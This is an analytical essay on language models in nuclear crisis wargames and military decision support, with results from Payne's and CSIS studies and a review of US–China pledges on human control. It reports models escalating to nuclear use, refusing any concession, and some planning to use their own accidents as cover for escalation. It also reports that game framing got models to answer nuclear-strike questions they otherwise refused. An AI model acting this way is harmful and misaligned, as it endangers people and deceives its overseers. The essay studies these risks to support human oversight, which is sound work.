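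*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals of around 1960. On every turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

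| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

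GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of this change. Still, a staff that tests a planning model only on problems without deadlines could misjudge the advice it would give in a crisis.

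Escalation also depended on which models played each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and their game ended by turn 7. A model's behaviour against one opponent is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to another.

Park and colleagues, who designed the planning architecture described earlier, cite Payne's study as evidence that language models can respond to an opponent and evaluate escalation. Their summary omits the nuclear strikes and the lack of concessions, which a commander would want to know about.

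### How much a game can show

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a big enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A model's refusal to concede may simply have been a way to win the game, whereas a real leader would have to live with the result.

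Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI used a different format and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and some of the wording. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

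GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. Some of the difference arises because a 2 per cent chance on each turn adds up to about 27 per cent over a game of average length. That is well below 64 per cent, so the repeated moves and the rules probably account for much of the rest. Claude never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, although an earlier version chose it in most of Payne's games.

Calling the exercise a game can change models' answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of these models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

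These percentages are poor forecasts of what military software would do, because armed forces give models their own instructions and documents, and people normally decide whether to act on a model's advice. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison.

Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt in their escalation scenarios five times per model, changing only the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asks once would never see this variation, but it can easily ask five times and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement would not prove the advice sound, since Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

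### False data and shared models

An opponent can also provoke predictable systems other than the port's network defence. White warns of "synthetic anomalies", false signals that lead software into a pre-emptive action the enemy has prepared for. In the search, somebody who knows that the drones descend towards human-sized heat sources could use a few heated dummies to draw them away from the raft. A third party could also fake one strong radio signal, which may be enough to start the drone and the patrol ship triggering each other's responses if *k* is above 1.

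Predictable restraint can also be exploited. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents came to predict GPT-5.2's restraint, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, opponents that had come to predict restraint failed to anticipate its sudden nuclear attacks. Random responses would make a system harder to trick, but also harder to reassure. Gemini was erratic throughout, and its opponents rated its announcements "not credible" 21 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Claude.

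Deception is more dangerous when many staffs use the same model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of thinking that lets somebody notice a surprise. If ten allied headquarters rely on one model and receive the same fake radar track, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one headquarters' assessment.

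If the model is commercial, an opponent may be able to buy access and rehearse the deception until it works. But when headquarters share a model, one correction can reach all of them. A sensible compromise is for at least one headquarters to use a different model and, where possible, a different sensor.

### Confidence thresholds and automatic pauses

White's first remedy is for commanders to set the confidence score the software must reach before it acts. They would require near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accept a lower score in fast defence, where waiting may be fatal. This should prevent some exchanges from starting. But if 1,000 predictions a month pass a 99 per cent threshold, and the scores are accurate, up to ten will be wrong. Convincing false data can also produce a very high score. A reader's comment beneath White's article adds that a confidence score reflects training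 data and choices made long before the crisis. The score also doesn't measure how the other side will respond.

Automatic pauses limit the exchange itself. Suppose the drone's radio may raise its power only twice in ten minutes unless a person approves more. With *k* at 1.5, the noise stops growing at about 7.6 times its starting strength, and the beacon stays audible. The rule works even if the patrol ship doesn't cooperate or know about it.

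The usual objection to pausing is that a force that pauses will lose to one that doesn't. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. The prediction depends on future AI that can do every mental task at least as well as people, and it is about winning a war, not avoiding one that neither side wants.

Lacey's point shows that a pause in close defence would be dangerous. An opponent who knew that a ship's missile defence stopped for five minutes after three shots would fire a fourth. It is much safer to pause actions against the other side, such as stronger jamming or a counterattack, while close defence keeps running. White similarly proposes that the automatic response to uncertainty should be defensive or a "silent standby". In the model, an uncertain system would then respond with a *k* of zero.

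White also proposes red teaming and random audits in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. Both are worthwhile, though White reports no trial of any of these proposals. One useful exercise would connect two automated systems, feed one a false signal, and measure how far the exchange goes before somebody stops it.

### Limits and channels agreed in advance

Opponents can also agree on limits before a crisis. These work best when each side can see whether the other is keeping them. For example, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea required ships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. A modern version could forbid jamming near distress frequencies, which anyone with a receiver can check. A promise that a person approves every attack is much harder to verify, because a missile launched with approval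 looks the same as one launched without it.

Communication may help too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. War broke out in 65 per cent of the 80 games without messages and 42.5 per cent of the 80 games with them. Nearly all the attacks came in the first round, before either side could read a message, so the prospect of communication seems to have reduced attacks more than the messages themselves did. Chupilkin warns against assuming that states would behave like the models.

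A telephone line between capitals is of little use in an exchange that lasts 40 seconds unless an automatic pause gives people time to use it. The side that had an accident must also admit it and be believed. In Payne's games, some models instead produced plans to use their own accidents as cover for further escalation.

### What the United States and China have said

In autumn 2026, the two governments agreed in writing to a dialogue and an incident channel, but their agreement on military decisions is known only from a spoken account.

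| Date | Source | Form | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | White House | Written | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents |
| 26 September | China's State Council | Written | The same two measures |
| 20 November | U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Spoken, on television | Humans involved in military decisions made with AI |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions weapons or human control. During the same visit, President Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on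 military crisis communications. Those communications may prove as useful as the AI channel, since a crew under attack may not know whether software was involved.

The November commitment came after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

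*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent making two different promises. The first is that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. The second, which is much narrower, is that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Jamming a drone or cutting off a network would probably not count as major, but an automated exchange could easily start with either. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each action to having switched the system on earlier. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.
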